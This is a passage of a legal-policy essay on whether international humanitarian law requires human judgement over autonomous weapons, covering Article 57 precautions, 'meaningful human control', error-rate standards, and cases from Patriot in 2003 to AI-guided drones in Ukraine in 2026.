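Most of the duties in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I fall on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Hardly anyone argues that "those" could include a weapon, since a weapon cannot join a treaty, stand trial or owe anybody a duty. *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, treats it as settled that IHL applies to humans and not to machines. The study drew partly on a workshop with 27 legal experts from states, international organisations and universities. All of them supported the view that autonomous weapons may add to human decisions on the use of force but not replace them.

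That agreement leaves open whether a person must make the judgment personally. Some duties let a person delegate the work. A taxpayer, for example, has to file a correct return but may let software do the arithmetic. A juror has to reach the verdict personally, and one who simply copied a computer's answer would fail in that duty even if the answer was right. The wording of Article 57 fits either kind of duty. It requires planners to do "everything feasible" to verify a target but does not specify how, and planners have long relied on radar, cameras and other people's reports.

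Bruun and colleagues found that states seem to agree on a middle position. Nothing in the treaties or customary law stops people from using autonomous functions to inform, support and carry out parts of the judgements that IHL requires, but such reliance has limits. The workshop participants gave four reasons for the limits:

- some rules expressly address humans;
- people cannot transfer accountability to machines;
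- some judgements depend too much on context for anyone to translate them into technical indicators;
- unlimited reliance would breach the Martens Clause, which preserves the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties are silent.

The point about context would weaken if machines became better at understanding it, but the other three points would apply even to a perfect machine. However, none of the four shows how much a person must decide, and states still disagree about that.

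### What counts as an attack

If a human must decide on each attack, it matters what counts as one attack. Suppose a commander launches a drone at dawn to hunt for enemy radars along a coast until evening, and it fires on five of them. That could be one attack lasting all day, five attacks, or more if every shot counts separately. If it is one attack, the commander can deliberate once, before launch. If every shot is an attack that someone must consider as it happens, no autonomous weapon can comply, because by definition nobody intervenes between activation and firing.

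Article 49 defines attacks as acts of violence but does not say where one ends and the next begins. The ICRC counts each engagement, even one with several shots, as a separate attack that begins at activation, so in the example there were five attacks and all of them began at six in the morning. It reasons that humans must make the legal assessments and cannot make them after activation, which will not persuade anyone who doubts that humans must make them. The ICRC also points to the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, which applies several of the rules on attacks when soldiers lay a mine rather than when somebody steps on it. That is better evidence, though the protocol covers only mines, booby-traps and similar devices.

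If an attack instead began only when the weapon found its target, Article 57's main duties would bind no one, because nobody is planning or deciding anything at that moment. The ICRC's reading avoids this problem by making the commander at dawn responsible for judging all five strikes.

Commanders also cannot define an attack as broadly as they like. Article 51(5)(a) prohibits bombardment that treats several clearly separated military objectives in a town as a single objective. Even where an attacker may count the military advantage of several strikes together, the ICRC insists that the attack as a whole be "a finite event with defined limits". A patrol that attacks any targets it finds until its fuel runs out would hardly meet that requirement.

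The ban on indiscriminate attacks raises a similar problem, because it requires attackers to aim at a "specific military objective". According to Bruun and colleagues, some lawyers think this can mean a class of targets, such as all radars of a certain type, while others think an attack with an autonomous weapon must have one particular target. States that own weapons like Israel's Harpy are unlikely to accept the stricter reading. It would probably make the Harpy unlawful even over an empty desert, since its crew does not know which radar it will strike.

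### Deliberation about each attack

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology and co-founder of ICRAC, made the best-known case for personal judgement in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argued that IHL and human rights law together imply that nobody may delegate the decision to kill to an automated process. A program can follow the rules of chess completely, but applying distinction and proportionality requires interpreting them in each new situation, much as a judge interprets the law in each case. Asaro also thought that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered the reasons for and against it, even if software might reach the same result.

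This explains what might be wrong with the perfect machine. Most people would object to a program that passed death sentences, even if it always reached the same decisions as good judges. They would think the defendant was owed a hearing before someone who could understand what was at stake and might refuse to pass the sentence.

The comparison with a court is weaker in war, because IHL allows soldiers to attack enemy combatants on the basis of their status, without considering each one. A gun crew shelling a trench does not deliberate about every soldier in it. Asaro could reply that somebody deliberated about shelling the trench, but a commander who sends an autonomous weapon against it has deliberated too, so the question is still how much one decision may cover. No article of the Protocol states the requirement Asaro describes. He inferred it and wanted a treaty to make it explicit.

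### A tool the user reasonably trusts

The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, first issued in 2015, also starts from the premise that the law binds persons, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It holds that the person using a weapon must comply with the law, but the weapon itself does not have to make legal determinations, even if it can select and engage targets. Michael Schmitt similarly applies the reasonable-commander test to the decision to launch. A guided missile cannot identify civilians, and nobody considers it unlawful for that reason.

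This answers the argument behind Burt's speech. Even if the rules require a human grasp of context and value, the person who launches the weapon has that grasp, and the weapon only needs to carry out that person's judgement reliably.

The manual still requires users to take precautions, and it says this duty may be more demanding when a weapon has more sophisticated autonomous functions. Its examples of such precautions are monitoring the weapon and making it deactivate automatically after a certain time.

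It is hard to say how much users must know about a weapon before they can reasonably trust it. A commander may know that a weapon passed its tests but not how it will behave in a particular valley in the rain. If knowing the test results were enough, the law would formally bind the commander but leave them little to judge.

Critics add that if a commander reasonably trusts a weapon and it kills civilians by mistake, there may be nobody to convict, because war crimes generally require intent or knowledge. The same is true when a well-tested missile loses its guidance and hits a school. In either case, the state can still be responsible for what its forces do. So the possible lack of a culprit does not prove that the law requires a human decision on every strike. But it is a good reason to require a commander to know more before making a single decision that may lead to dozens of strikes.

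### Predicting and limiting the effects

The ICRC has tried to specify what the user must know. On 12 May 2021, it recommended that states prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and regulate the rest by limiting their targets, duration, area, scale and situations of use, and by requiring human supervision and the ability to intervene (ICRC, 2021). It has since emphasised that its aim is "not to ban all autonomous weapons" (ICRC, 2026).

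The legal basis is the ban on indiscriminate attacks. The ICRC says in its March 2026 position paper that, to comply with this ban, the user has to understand the weapon's sensors and target profile, how it may fail, and how it will react if the enemy tries to deceive it. The ICRC compares this with precision-guided munitions, whose users need to know whether a smokescreen will defeat a laser or false signals will mislead a satellite receiver. Using an autonomous weapon against troop carriers would be an indiscriminate attack if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it.

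In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC supported draft provisions that would require human judgement and control, and would require weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. It also asked states to restore the rule from earlier drafts that limited targets to military objectives by nature.

It is unclear how exact a prediction has to be. The ICRC doubts that anyone can lawfully use a complex swarm whose behaviour can be forecast only as a range of probabilities. Gunners also know only the probable pattern in which their shells will fall, but most shells land within a known distance of a point the gunner chose, while a swarm might find its targets anywhere within its range. The user therefore needs a reliable bound on what the weapon might do, and a probabilistic forecast can provide one if the weapon's area and targets are narrow enough. Bruun and colleagues report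 that states disagree about whether unpredictability should be a ground for prohibition, and that several think it depends on the context.

The United States and the ICRC are closer than the diplomatic dispute over a treaty suggests. Both accept that a person can make the legal judgement before the weapon has found its target. They disagree more about how much that person must know and whether states should set the necessary limits in new law.

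### Verifying and cancelling when nobody is watching

The user of an autonomous weapon can verify in advance that a target profile describes military radars and that the search area contains no similar civilian equipment. The weapon then checks the object it finds against the profile, perhaps seconds before it strikes. Asaro would not accept this as a substitute for human verification. The United States thinks it can be enough if the planners had good reason to trust the match and could not feasibly do more. The ICRC thinks attackers must also keep gathering information up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. It does not consider instructions given beforehand sufficient by themselves.

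Article 57(2)(b) says an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it "becomes apparent" that it is unlawful, but does not say who must do this. Lawyers generally apply the duty to the people carrying out the attack, though the wording could also allow a machine to cancel it. But if nobody is monitoring the attack, its unlawfulness cannot become apparent to any person, and an army might escape the duty this way.

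Britain's reading makes this problem worse. When Britain ratified the Protocol, it declared that the duty extends only to those with "the authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. Once a weapon is out of radio contact, nobody can do either, so on this reading the duty applies to no one.

The ICRC closes much of the gap by relying on the duty to take feasible precautions in choosing a weapon. It argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself excuse a failure to take precautions that another weapon would have made feasible. A commander who could have used a weapon that someone can stop in time may therefore have had to use it. This matters most for weapons that act too fast for a human to intervene. The argument does not help if the only practical alternative was an unguided rocket, because nobody can recall that either.

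A machine's own abort function can serve the rule's purpose, for example by breaking off an attack when a bus drives into view. The ICRC holds that such features do not in themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions, but that they matter when an attacker chooses between autonomous weapons. It wants users to be able to monitor and deactivate their weapons. Where they cannot, it wants the weapon to destroy or neutralise itself, and to have a backup mechanism that switches it off once it no longer serves its military purpose. The American manual also treats automatic deactivation as a precaution that a person takes.

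So the abort function can count towards the duty, as a precaution taken by whoever built it in or chose the weapon because of it. How far it counts depends on which changes it can detect. A camera can detect the bus, but not the distant surrender that made the supply depot less valuable. To deal with that kind of change, the weapon needs a link to someone who would know about it, or a time limit so short that the change is unlikely to happen within it.

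### Setting the parameters

Burt told Paul Flynn that setting the parameters of a ship's weapon was "the human element". But people set the parameters of every autonomous weapon, so if this is enough to make a weapon acceptable, Burt's "they will not" applies to almost none of them. Otherwise, the Royal Navy needs a different justification for its missile-defence guns.

A better defence of existing autonomous weapons rests on how they are used. The ICRC (2016) deliberately chose a definition broad enough to include them, so that it could examine what makes some of them acceptable. Those are acceptable largely because they are usually used against military targets, with no civilians nearby and an operator watching. On the open sea, an object diving at a warship at the speed of a missile is very unlikely to be anything else. An officer who switches a gun like Phalanx to automatic can therefore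 judge beforehand that whatever it fires at will almost certainly be a lawful target, and somebody can stop it if the situation changes.

The legal significance of setting a weapon's parameters depends on what they are. An officer who tells a weapon to fire at fast objects approaching the ship during the next hour can foresee nearly every engagement. Telling it instead to attack anyone carrying a long object anywhere in a province until further notice would leave most of the difficult judgements to the machine.

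It also matters who set the parameters. An engineer who compiled a library of radar signatures three years ago did not plan or decide upon today's attack. Article 57 puts the duty on the commander, who needs to know what is in the library before relying on it. Burt was right that setting parameters can be a meaningful human contribution, but a person can make the same contribution to a LAR that fires at tanks in an empty desert, and he had told the House that LARs would not meet the law.

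### An attack on a convoy

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) has published a set of fictional military scenarios that governments can use to test their legal views. UNIDIR's *Navigating international humanitarian law in the age of autonomy* explains that the set contains 43 scenarios, with legal questions but no answers. One question in the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis of LAWS* (Persi Paoli, Puscas and Afina, 2026) is whether international humanitarian law requires precautions to be taken by a human, followed by "On what legal basis?"

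In one scenario, a state called Alpha wants to destroy an enemy supply convoy at night. The convoy has two armoured vehicles, two military cargo trucks and an unknown number of commercial vehicles. One of the commercial vehicles carries special munitions or air-defence parts, but Alpha does not know which one. The convoy keeps mixing with civilian traffic on narrow roads. Alpha wants to strike near a canal bridge before the vehicles disperse into a more populated area, and clouds will make its sensors less reliable within the hour. Alpha may attack only military objectives it has positively identified.

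If Alpha's commander released an autonomous weapon over the whole corridor until morning, set to attack supply vehicles, nobody could predict what it would hit. The limits below are one possible solution, and they make the judgement much easier.

| Limit | Possible setting | What the commander can then judge | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target type | Armoured vehicles only | Targets are military by nature | A crew member may be surrendering |
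| Area | The bridge and 200 metres of road on each side | Which homes, people and structures are at risk | A civilian car may stop beside a target |
| Duration | Ten minutes | Traffic, weather and the value of the attack | The convoy may arrive late |
| Number of engagements | Two | The greatest number of strikes | Both could hit the wrong vehicles |

The time limit has a large effect on the risk of error. Suppose 30 civilian vehicles cross the bridge each hour, and the weapon mistakes one in a hundred for a target. In ten minutes it would see five of them, and the chance of at least one mistaken attack would be about 5%. In four hours it would see 120, and the chance would be about 70%. If r is the number of civilian vehicles per hour, t the time in hours and f the chance of a mistake about each vehicle, the chance of at least one mistake is

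1 − (1 − f)^(rt).

This assumes that the mistakes are independent and that no limit on engagements stops the weapon first. If the convoy is late, the weapon switches off after ten minutes and the commander has to decide again, with new information about the traffic and the clouds.

Even with these limits, the attack could be unlawful. The commander still has to consider damage to the bridge and canal, and the weapon should probably not fire if another vehicle is too close to the target. Someone watching a video feed could help with both. In one variation of the scenario, military trucks resemble commercial ones, which is a good reason to leave them off the target list.

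The limits also have a military drawback, because the most valuable vehicle in the convoy escapes. This lorry is a military objective because of its cargo, which cannot be identified from the lorry's shape. A target profile broad enough to include it could also include ordinary civilian lorries. If intelligence later identified the lorry, a person could select it for attack. The autonomous weapon could do only part of the mission, and an army under pressure might be tempted to relax the settings.

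### Meaningful human control

Campaigners use "meaningful human control" to mean the human involvement that they say every attack must retain. The group Article 36 brought the phrase into use in its April 2013 paper on British policy, which called for such control over "individual attacks". The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude token involvement, such as pressing a button whenever a computer displays a prompt, without understanding the reason for it.

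Richard Moyes, of the same group, listed the main elements in 2016. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user should have accurate information about the purpose of the attack, the weapon and its surroundings. People should be able to make a timely judgement and intervene in time, and someone should be accountable. This list is much more informative than the phrase alone, but it leaves open how reliable the technology must be and how long one judgement remains timely.

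The United States has objected to "meaningful human control" as vague and has preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It argued in Geneva in 2018 that a person could control every function of a weapon while exercising hardly any judgement, by reflexively approving each recommended strike. That is a fair criticism of "control", though Article 36 had added "meaningful" to deal with the same problem. Neither "appropriate" nor the UK's "context-appropriate human involvement" is more precise than "meaningful".

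Persi Paoli and colleagues distinguish "control" from "judgement". People often take "control" to mean operating the weapon directly, whereas "judgement" covers the wider process from the weapon's design to the decision on when and how to use force. In the convoy example, the commander exercises judgement by choosing the bridge and the ten minutes, and control by being able to switch the weapon off. CCW members agreed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to compliance with IHL. By June 2026, their draft text referred to an "appropriate level of human judgement and control", which would depend partly on the operational context.

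The vagueness of "meaningful human control" has helped governments with very different views keep negotiating, and the phrase has spread beyond campaigners. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, urged states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force". But the ICRC had earlier told the UN Secretary-General that the need for control should guide a treaty even if the treaty did not expressly require "human control". Its August working paper described realistic testing and predictable targeting functions as essential to making control meaningful. Two officers could disagree about whether control over the convoy attack was meaningful, but they could easily check whether the weapon had switched off after ten minutes.

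## How well a weapon must perform, and how soldiers and machines have performed

Burt told the House of Commons that autonomous weapons would not meet the law, but he did not say how well a weapon would have to perform to meet it. Soldiers also kill civilians by mistake, and artillery shells hit people nobody aimed at. Whether one mistake in every fifty attacks is acceptable may depend on what the weapon is compared with.

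### Four standards

Both sides of the debate move between at least four standards, often without saying which one they are using:

- No errors: the weapon must never attack a protected person or object by mistake.
- The average soldier: the weapon must make mistakes no more often than soldiers doing the same job.
- The best available alternative: the weapon must be expected to harm civilians no more than any other means the attacker could feasibly use for a similar military result.
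- Reasonable conduct in each case: the people who plan and launch each attack must act as a reasonable person would with the information they have.

Hardly anyone openly defends the no-error standard, because it would outlaw rifles as well as autonomous weapons. People still apply it when they treat a single accident as proof that a weapon is unlawful.

Heyns reported that supporters of autonomous weapons prefer to compare them with the people who would otherwise make the decisions, whose conduct "is not always a very high standard". This comparison is intuitive, but Additional Protocol I does not mention an average soldier. Comparing a weapon with the best available alternative has a firmer legal basis, since Article 57 requires attackers to choose the means and methods that minimise civilian harm. Heyns noted that if machines could comply with the rules better than people, armies might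 be obliged to use them. But beating the alternatives is not enough. An army whose only other weapon is a wildly inaccurate rocket may not use a slightly more accurate one on a town.

The standard of reasonable conduct is closest to the test that the judges applied to General Galić. This standard applies to people and to particular attacks, so an error rate alone cannot determine whether it has been met.

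### A weapon with a known error rate

Suppose an autonomous weapon makes 20 mistaken attacks in 1,000 engagements. Soldiers on the ground would make 50 in the same situations, and crews flying drones by remote control would make 10. The weapon fails the no-error standard but beats the average soldier. It is not the best available alternative if the army has enough drone crews, but it may be if the enemy jams the drones' radio links.

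These averages can hide a great deal. The weapon's mistakes might be distributed like this:

| Conditions | Engagements | Weapon's mistakes | Soldiers' mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 900 | 2 (0.2%) | 40 (4.4%) |
| Dusk | 100 | 18 (18%) | 10 (10%) |
| All | 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 50 (5%) |

The weapon is far better than soldiers by day and much worse at dusk. A commander who knew this could use the weapon by day and send soldiers at dusk, which would reduce the expected number of mistakes from 20 to 12. A commander who released it at dusk because its average error rate was only 2% would be unreasonable. If nobody had tested it at dusk, the commander would need a good reason to assume it would work.

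Suppose that one of the two daylight mistakes is an attack on a girl pushing a wheelbarrow, because the software took the handles for a gun. No soldier would have made that mistake. A supporter of the weapon could reply that it makes 30 fewer mistaken attacks per thousand than soldiers do, and that a civilian's death is just as bad when a frightened soldier causes it. That is a serious argument for buying the weapon, but it does not settle whether this attack was lawful. Article 57 applies to each attack, so a commander cannot offset a civilian killed in one attack against civilians spared in others.

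The answer depends mostly on what the commander could have foreseen. If nobody had reason to expect the weapon to attack wheelbarrows, its low error rate is good evidence that trusting it was reasonable. That defence is much weaker after the first such attack, because every copy of the weapon runs the same software and may attack the next wheelbarrow too. An army can infer little from one soldier's mistake about what its other soldiers will do. A low average error rate therefore cannot justify using the weapon where its owner has reason to expect the same error again.

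Artillery is an imperfect precedent. A shell may also kill a child whom no soldier would have shot, and the attack may still be lawful. But the gunners aimed at something else, so the child's death is incidental harm, and the legal test is whether they expected it to be excessive. The weapon in the example selected the girl as its target, which raises the question of whether the people who launched it did everything feasible to verify what it would attack.

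### Arkin's case for robots

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the best-known argument that machines could do better than soldiers, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He thought that robots could eventually behave more ethically than people on the battlefield, though not perfectly. His main reason was that a robot does not have to protect itself and so can risk waiting before firing.

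Arkin also argued that robots would not act out of fear, anger or revenge, and that they could combine information from more sensors faster than a person can. They might avoid what psychologists call scenario fulfilment, in which people under stress fit new information into a story they already believe. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The crew believed it was a fighter diving to attack, although the ship's Aegis system had recorded it climbing. Arkin added that a robot working beside soldiers could record and report their crimes, which might deter them.

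His design included an "ethical governor", a program that sits between the robot's decision to fire and its weapon. It blocks any attack that would break a coded prohibition, and allows other attacks only if the robot's orders and rules of engagement positively call for them. The program then looks for the weapon and aiming point that would do the least harm to civilians.

For evidence about soldiers, Arkin relied on a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's Mental Health Advisory Team, which questioned about 1,300 soldiers and 450 marines in Iraq in 2006. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that non-combatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. About 10% admitted to mistreating non-combatants by unnecessarily hitting or kicking them or damaging their property. Only 55% of the soldiers and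 40% of the marines said they would report a comrade for injuring or killing an innocent non-combatant. Those with high levels of anger, heavy combat experience or signs of mental illness were more likely to have mistreated people, which fits Arkin's view that emotion is part of the problem.

Arkin used these alarming figures to compare soldiers at their worst with robots that nobody had built. The survey covered attitudes and admitted mistreatment, most of it far less serious than killing. It did not count mistaken attacks, so it gives no error rate to compare with a robot's. It also describes troops in one gruelling counter-insurgency campaign.

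Critics also object to Arkin's account of emotion. Human Rights Watch argued in *Losing Humanity* that compassion restrains soldiers, and that people may refuse an order to fire on civilians. A robot without anger would not commit a massacre in revenge, but it would carry out an order for one if its owner removed the prohibition from Arkin's governor software.

The governor also depends on recognition, since a rule against attacking people who have surrendered does nothing until the robot has detected a surrender.

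The benefit Arkin emphasised most, that a robot does not need to defend itself, does not depend on autonomy. A crew flying a drone from a distant base can also wait before firing, because nobody is shooting at them. Autonomy helps only where a remote crew cannot do the job, for example because the enemy jams the link or events move too fast. His argument for robots is therefore stronger when the alternative is frightened infantry at a checkpoint than when it is a remotely piloted drone.

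Arkin was more cautious than many who cite him. He expected these robots to work alongside soldiers on narrow tasks such as countering snipers. In 2013 he supported a moratorium until they could comply with the law, though not a ban. He believed that compliance was possible, but Burt denied this and also refused a moratorium.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The best-documented failures of a highly automated weapon were those of the American Patriot during the invasion of Iraq. The Patriot is a ground-based system that tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at those it classifies as hostile. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

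On the night of 22 March 2003 a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot's computer classified the Tornado, as it began its descent, as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent a coded radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its transponder had lost power without warning the aircrew. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence within their rules of engagement.

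The British board of inquiry found many contributory causes. The classification criteria were very broad because the programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles worldwide rather than those Iraq was known to have. The battery had not loaded a second set of identification codes that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture. The board called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from headquarters. The army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

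Commanders responded by keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before a missile was fired. This precaution failed on 2 April. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and led an army study of the shootings, explains that radar interference had created the false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that the crews should prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the order caused the first launcher that became ready to fire. With no ballistic missile to intercept, the interceptor homed in on a US Navy F-18 and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

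The error rate in this record depends on what the errors are counted against. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counted 11 engagements by American Patriots, of which nine hit ballistic missiles and two hit friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18%. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, which means the Patriots shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 flights. The board estimated that about 60 Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very small chance of failure each time could kill someone.

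Both figures are correct. A pilot would care most about the risk per flight, while an officer deciding whether to trust the next alarm would care most about the share of alarms that are false. Neither figure includes the people the Patriots may have saved. No Iraqi missile that they engaged killed anyone or did any damage to coalition forces, and manual control is too slow against most ballistic missiles. Tighter criteria, working identification codes and a less automatic procedure would have been better, but it is not clear that switching the system off would have been.

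The crews met the standard of reasonable conduct better than their army did. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but according to Hawley the developers never fully fixed the fault and information about it did not reach the training courses. He had warned about the dangers of automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper. The Defense Science Board also found that the largely automatic procedure, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to Iraq, and it called for more operator control.

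The dead were allied aircrew, so the shootings did not breach the rule of distinction, which protects civilians. But a computer that misidentifies a descending Tornado as a missile could do the same with an airliner. People also made such errors in that campaign. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

Hawley concluded that people are very poor at watching a mostly reliable machine for hours and then spotting when it goes wrong. In his view, an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice a fully automated one. That undermines any claim that a ship or missile battery is safe merely because somebody could press a stop button.

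### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Unlike Patriot, which targeted objects in the sky, the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge, can attack people. A UN panel reported on its use in Libya in March 2020 but did not say outright that one had killed anybody without human supervision. *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case by Rešlová on the ICRC's website, reproduces the panel's paragraphs with an article from The Verge that examines them. The panel wrote that remotely piloted aircraft "or" autonomous weapons such as the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating troops and convoys. It added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to be able to attack without a data link, which describes a capability rather than a particular strike.

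Experts disagreed about how to read this. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drone warfare, thought the panel had heavily implied that the drones picked targets using machine learning. Jack McDonald of King's College London replied that a Kargu-2 could be used that way, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". Howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, so it is hard to attribute any death to a particular weapon. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* (2021) reported that the manufacturer, STM, denied the drone could strike autonomously. STM's own publicity, however, had described machine-learning software for use against vehicles and people. Wreckage would not necessarily settle the matter because, as Kallenborn noted, a Kargu-2 looks exactly the same whether a person or a program is choosing its target.

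Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, argued in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) that the search for the first robot killing distracts from whether the attacks were lawful. Retreating soldiers are still lawful targets, but some of those left behind in a rout will be wounded or trying to surrender. Nasu suggested that weapon-detecting software could treat a dropped rifle as a sign of surrender, though some soldiers will be unable to drop theirs. Like the ICRC, he thought knowingly using a drone that could not spare such people might amount to denying quarter.

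Nasu nevertheless thought that commanders could use such drones lawfully in areas without civilians, and asked why a drone that picks out soldiers should be less humane than artillery that kills many people at once. This argument is persuasive if the commander would otherwise have used artillery and the drone is as accurate as Nasu assumed for the sake of argument. Libya provides no evidence on accuracy, because nobody has published how many people the drones attacked there, or how many of them were civilians, wounded or surrendering.

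### The filling station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian Molniya drone exploded near a filling station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away from it, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kramer (2026) reported in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Ukrainian investigators believed the drone had chosen its own final target. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called it the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a targeting system killing civilians.

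The investigators examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with a pilot. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the drone that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars. Ukrainian officials said the module was unencrypted, so they could see its stored images of the terrain and the code listing the kinds of object it was trained to attack, including propane tanks.

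Some of this evidence is weaker than the rest. The lack of an antenna does not show that a drone selects its own targets, since a drone that flies to programmed coordinates does not need one either, and a computer module may only navigate. The code distinguishes a weapon that selects targets from one that does not, but only officials from Ukraine, which is at war with Russia, have described it. The Times photographed modules in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but Meduza noted that the article does not show the wreckage of the fatal drone. The Ukrainian account is probably right because it is detailed and consistent, and it is much better evidence of autonomous use than anything from Libya.

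On that account, the operators chose the filling station in advance, loaded the images that would guide the drone there, and used software trained to recognise certain objects. The drone had only to find one of those objects, most likely a propane tank, and steer into it. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reported that the drone failed to get round a building on the way and exploded against a wall.

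The immediate failure was in steering, and human pilots crash drones too. Nothing suggests that the software selected Bubynets or either of the men as a target, so the case does not show a machine mistaking a civilian for a soldier. A single crash also does not give an error rate, because nobody outside Russia knows how many of these drones reached their targets or what they hit.

The more important failure of distinction probably came before launch. A filling station is normally a civilian object, though it can become a military objective if, for example, it fuels army vehicles. Ukrainian air defence officials described the pumps and tanks as civilian objects, and Kramer found no clear reason for the choice of targets. If the officials were right, the people who sent the drone broke the rule of distinction, and better software would only have made an unlawful attack more accurate. Critics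 of Arkin feared that robots would carry out unlawful attacks when ordered to.

The case is relevant to autonomy because a program that recognises propane tanks cannot tell from their shape whether they supply an army or a family's kitchen. The drone also had no radio link, so nobody could call it off when people appeared near the station. A pilot watching the video might have called off the attack, but might not have if ordered to hit a civilian filling station.

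The drone had what Burt called "the human element", since its operators set the place, the route and the type of target. Vadym Kushnikov, a Ukrainian drone expert, called it "a preprogrammed tool". But it selected its own target after launch, so it was a LAR under the definition Burt had accepted.

### Other reports from Ukraine

The other cases that came to light in 2026 provide even less information about error rates. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) summarised a New Scientist report about the test near Bakhmut, two years earlier, in which autonomous drones killed two Russian soldiers. A manufacturer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, said that ten quadcopters had flown to the front with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quoted him as saying, "We just launch it and we know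 everything will be dead." If that is accurate, the drones did not distinguish lawful targets from unlawful ones. The test could have been lawful only if whoever launched them had good reason to expect nothing but lawful targets in the area. A soldier who tried to surrender would have had no protection. Ukrainian rules prohibit fully autonomous targeting in the final stage of an attack.

Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov told Kramer (2026), in *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*, that Ukraine has since used strikes on Russian-occupied Crimea to test a drone that picks its own targets. The drone was not yet in mass production, and by late August there were no reports of deaths from those strikes. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian soldier, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because they are camouflaged. Missing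 a lawful target breaks no rule, but an army may be tempted to compensate by lowering the threshold at which its weapons fire, which would also lead them to attack more civilians.

*The Role of Artificial Intelligence*, published by the US Marine Corps University, states that the available evidence indicates fewer civilian casualties when states use AI in proxy wars. But the passage concerns remotely controlled drones and robots, so any reduction may come from precision and the crews' safety rather than from machines choosing targets. Kramer reports a more modest argument, that weapons able to observe a target before striking it are safer than shells that cannot. This is plausible for a given target, but cheap, accurate drones may also lead an army to attack places it would never have shelled. Testing the argument would require counts of civilian harm from comparable attacks with and without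 the AI software, and no army has published them.

### People who approve what software recommends

Recent experience with software that only recommends targets suggests that having a person approve each one is not enough to secure compliance. In the 2026 war in Iran, American forces used Maven, a targeting platform built by Palantir, and struck 1,000 targets on the first day and more than 13,000 by 9 April, according to US Central Command figures in Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. The first day's total averages one target every minute and a half, though many teams can work at once and may have prepared their targets long before. Military Times reported that former officials blamed humans, not AI, for a strike on a school, because people had fed Maven out-of-date information. If so, people introduced the error and human approval failed to catch it.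 In Gaza, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mostly to check that the target was male. The Israeli military replied that its analysts examine every target independently. The record of these programs shows that approval is worth little unless the person giving it has up-to-date information, enough time to check it and a real chance to refuse. Neither program is an autonomous weapon, and their record does not show that autonomous weapons would do better.

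## Whether existing law is enough to prevent unlawful autonomous weapons

Burt told the House that existing law "should prevent" the development of LARs, a claim about what the law achieves in practice as well as what it forbids. The main IHL procedure for stopping an unlawful weapon before it reaches a battlefield is the weapons review required by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which each state carries out on its own weapons.

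### How a weapons review works

Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", so reviewers examine how an army plans to use a weapon as well as the weapon itself. A weapon bought abroad counts as new to the buyer, even if the seller has used it for years. The duty to review starts when a state begins to study a weapon, because changing the design still costs little then.

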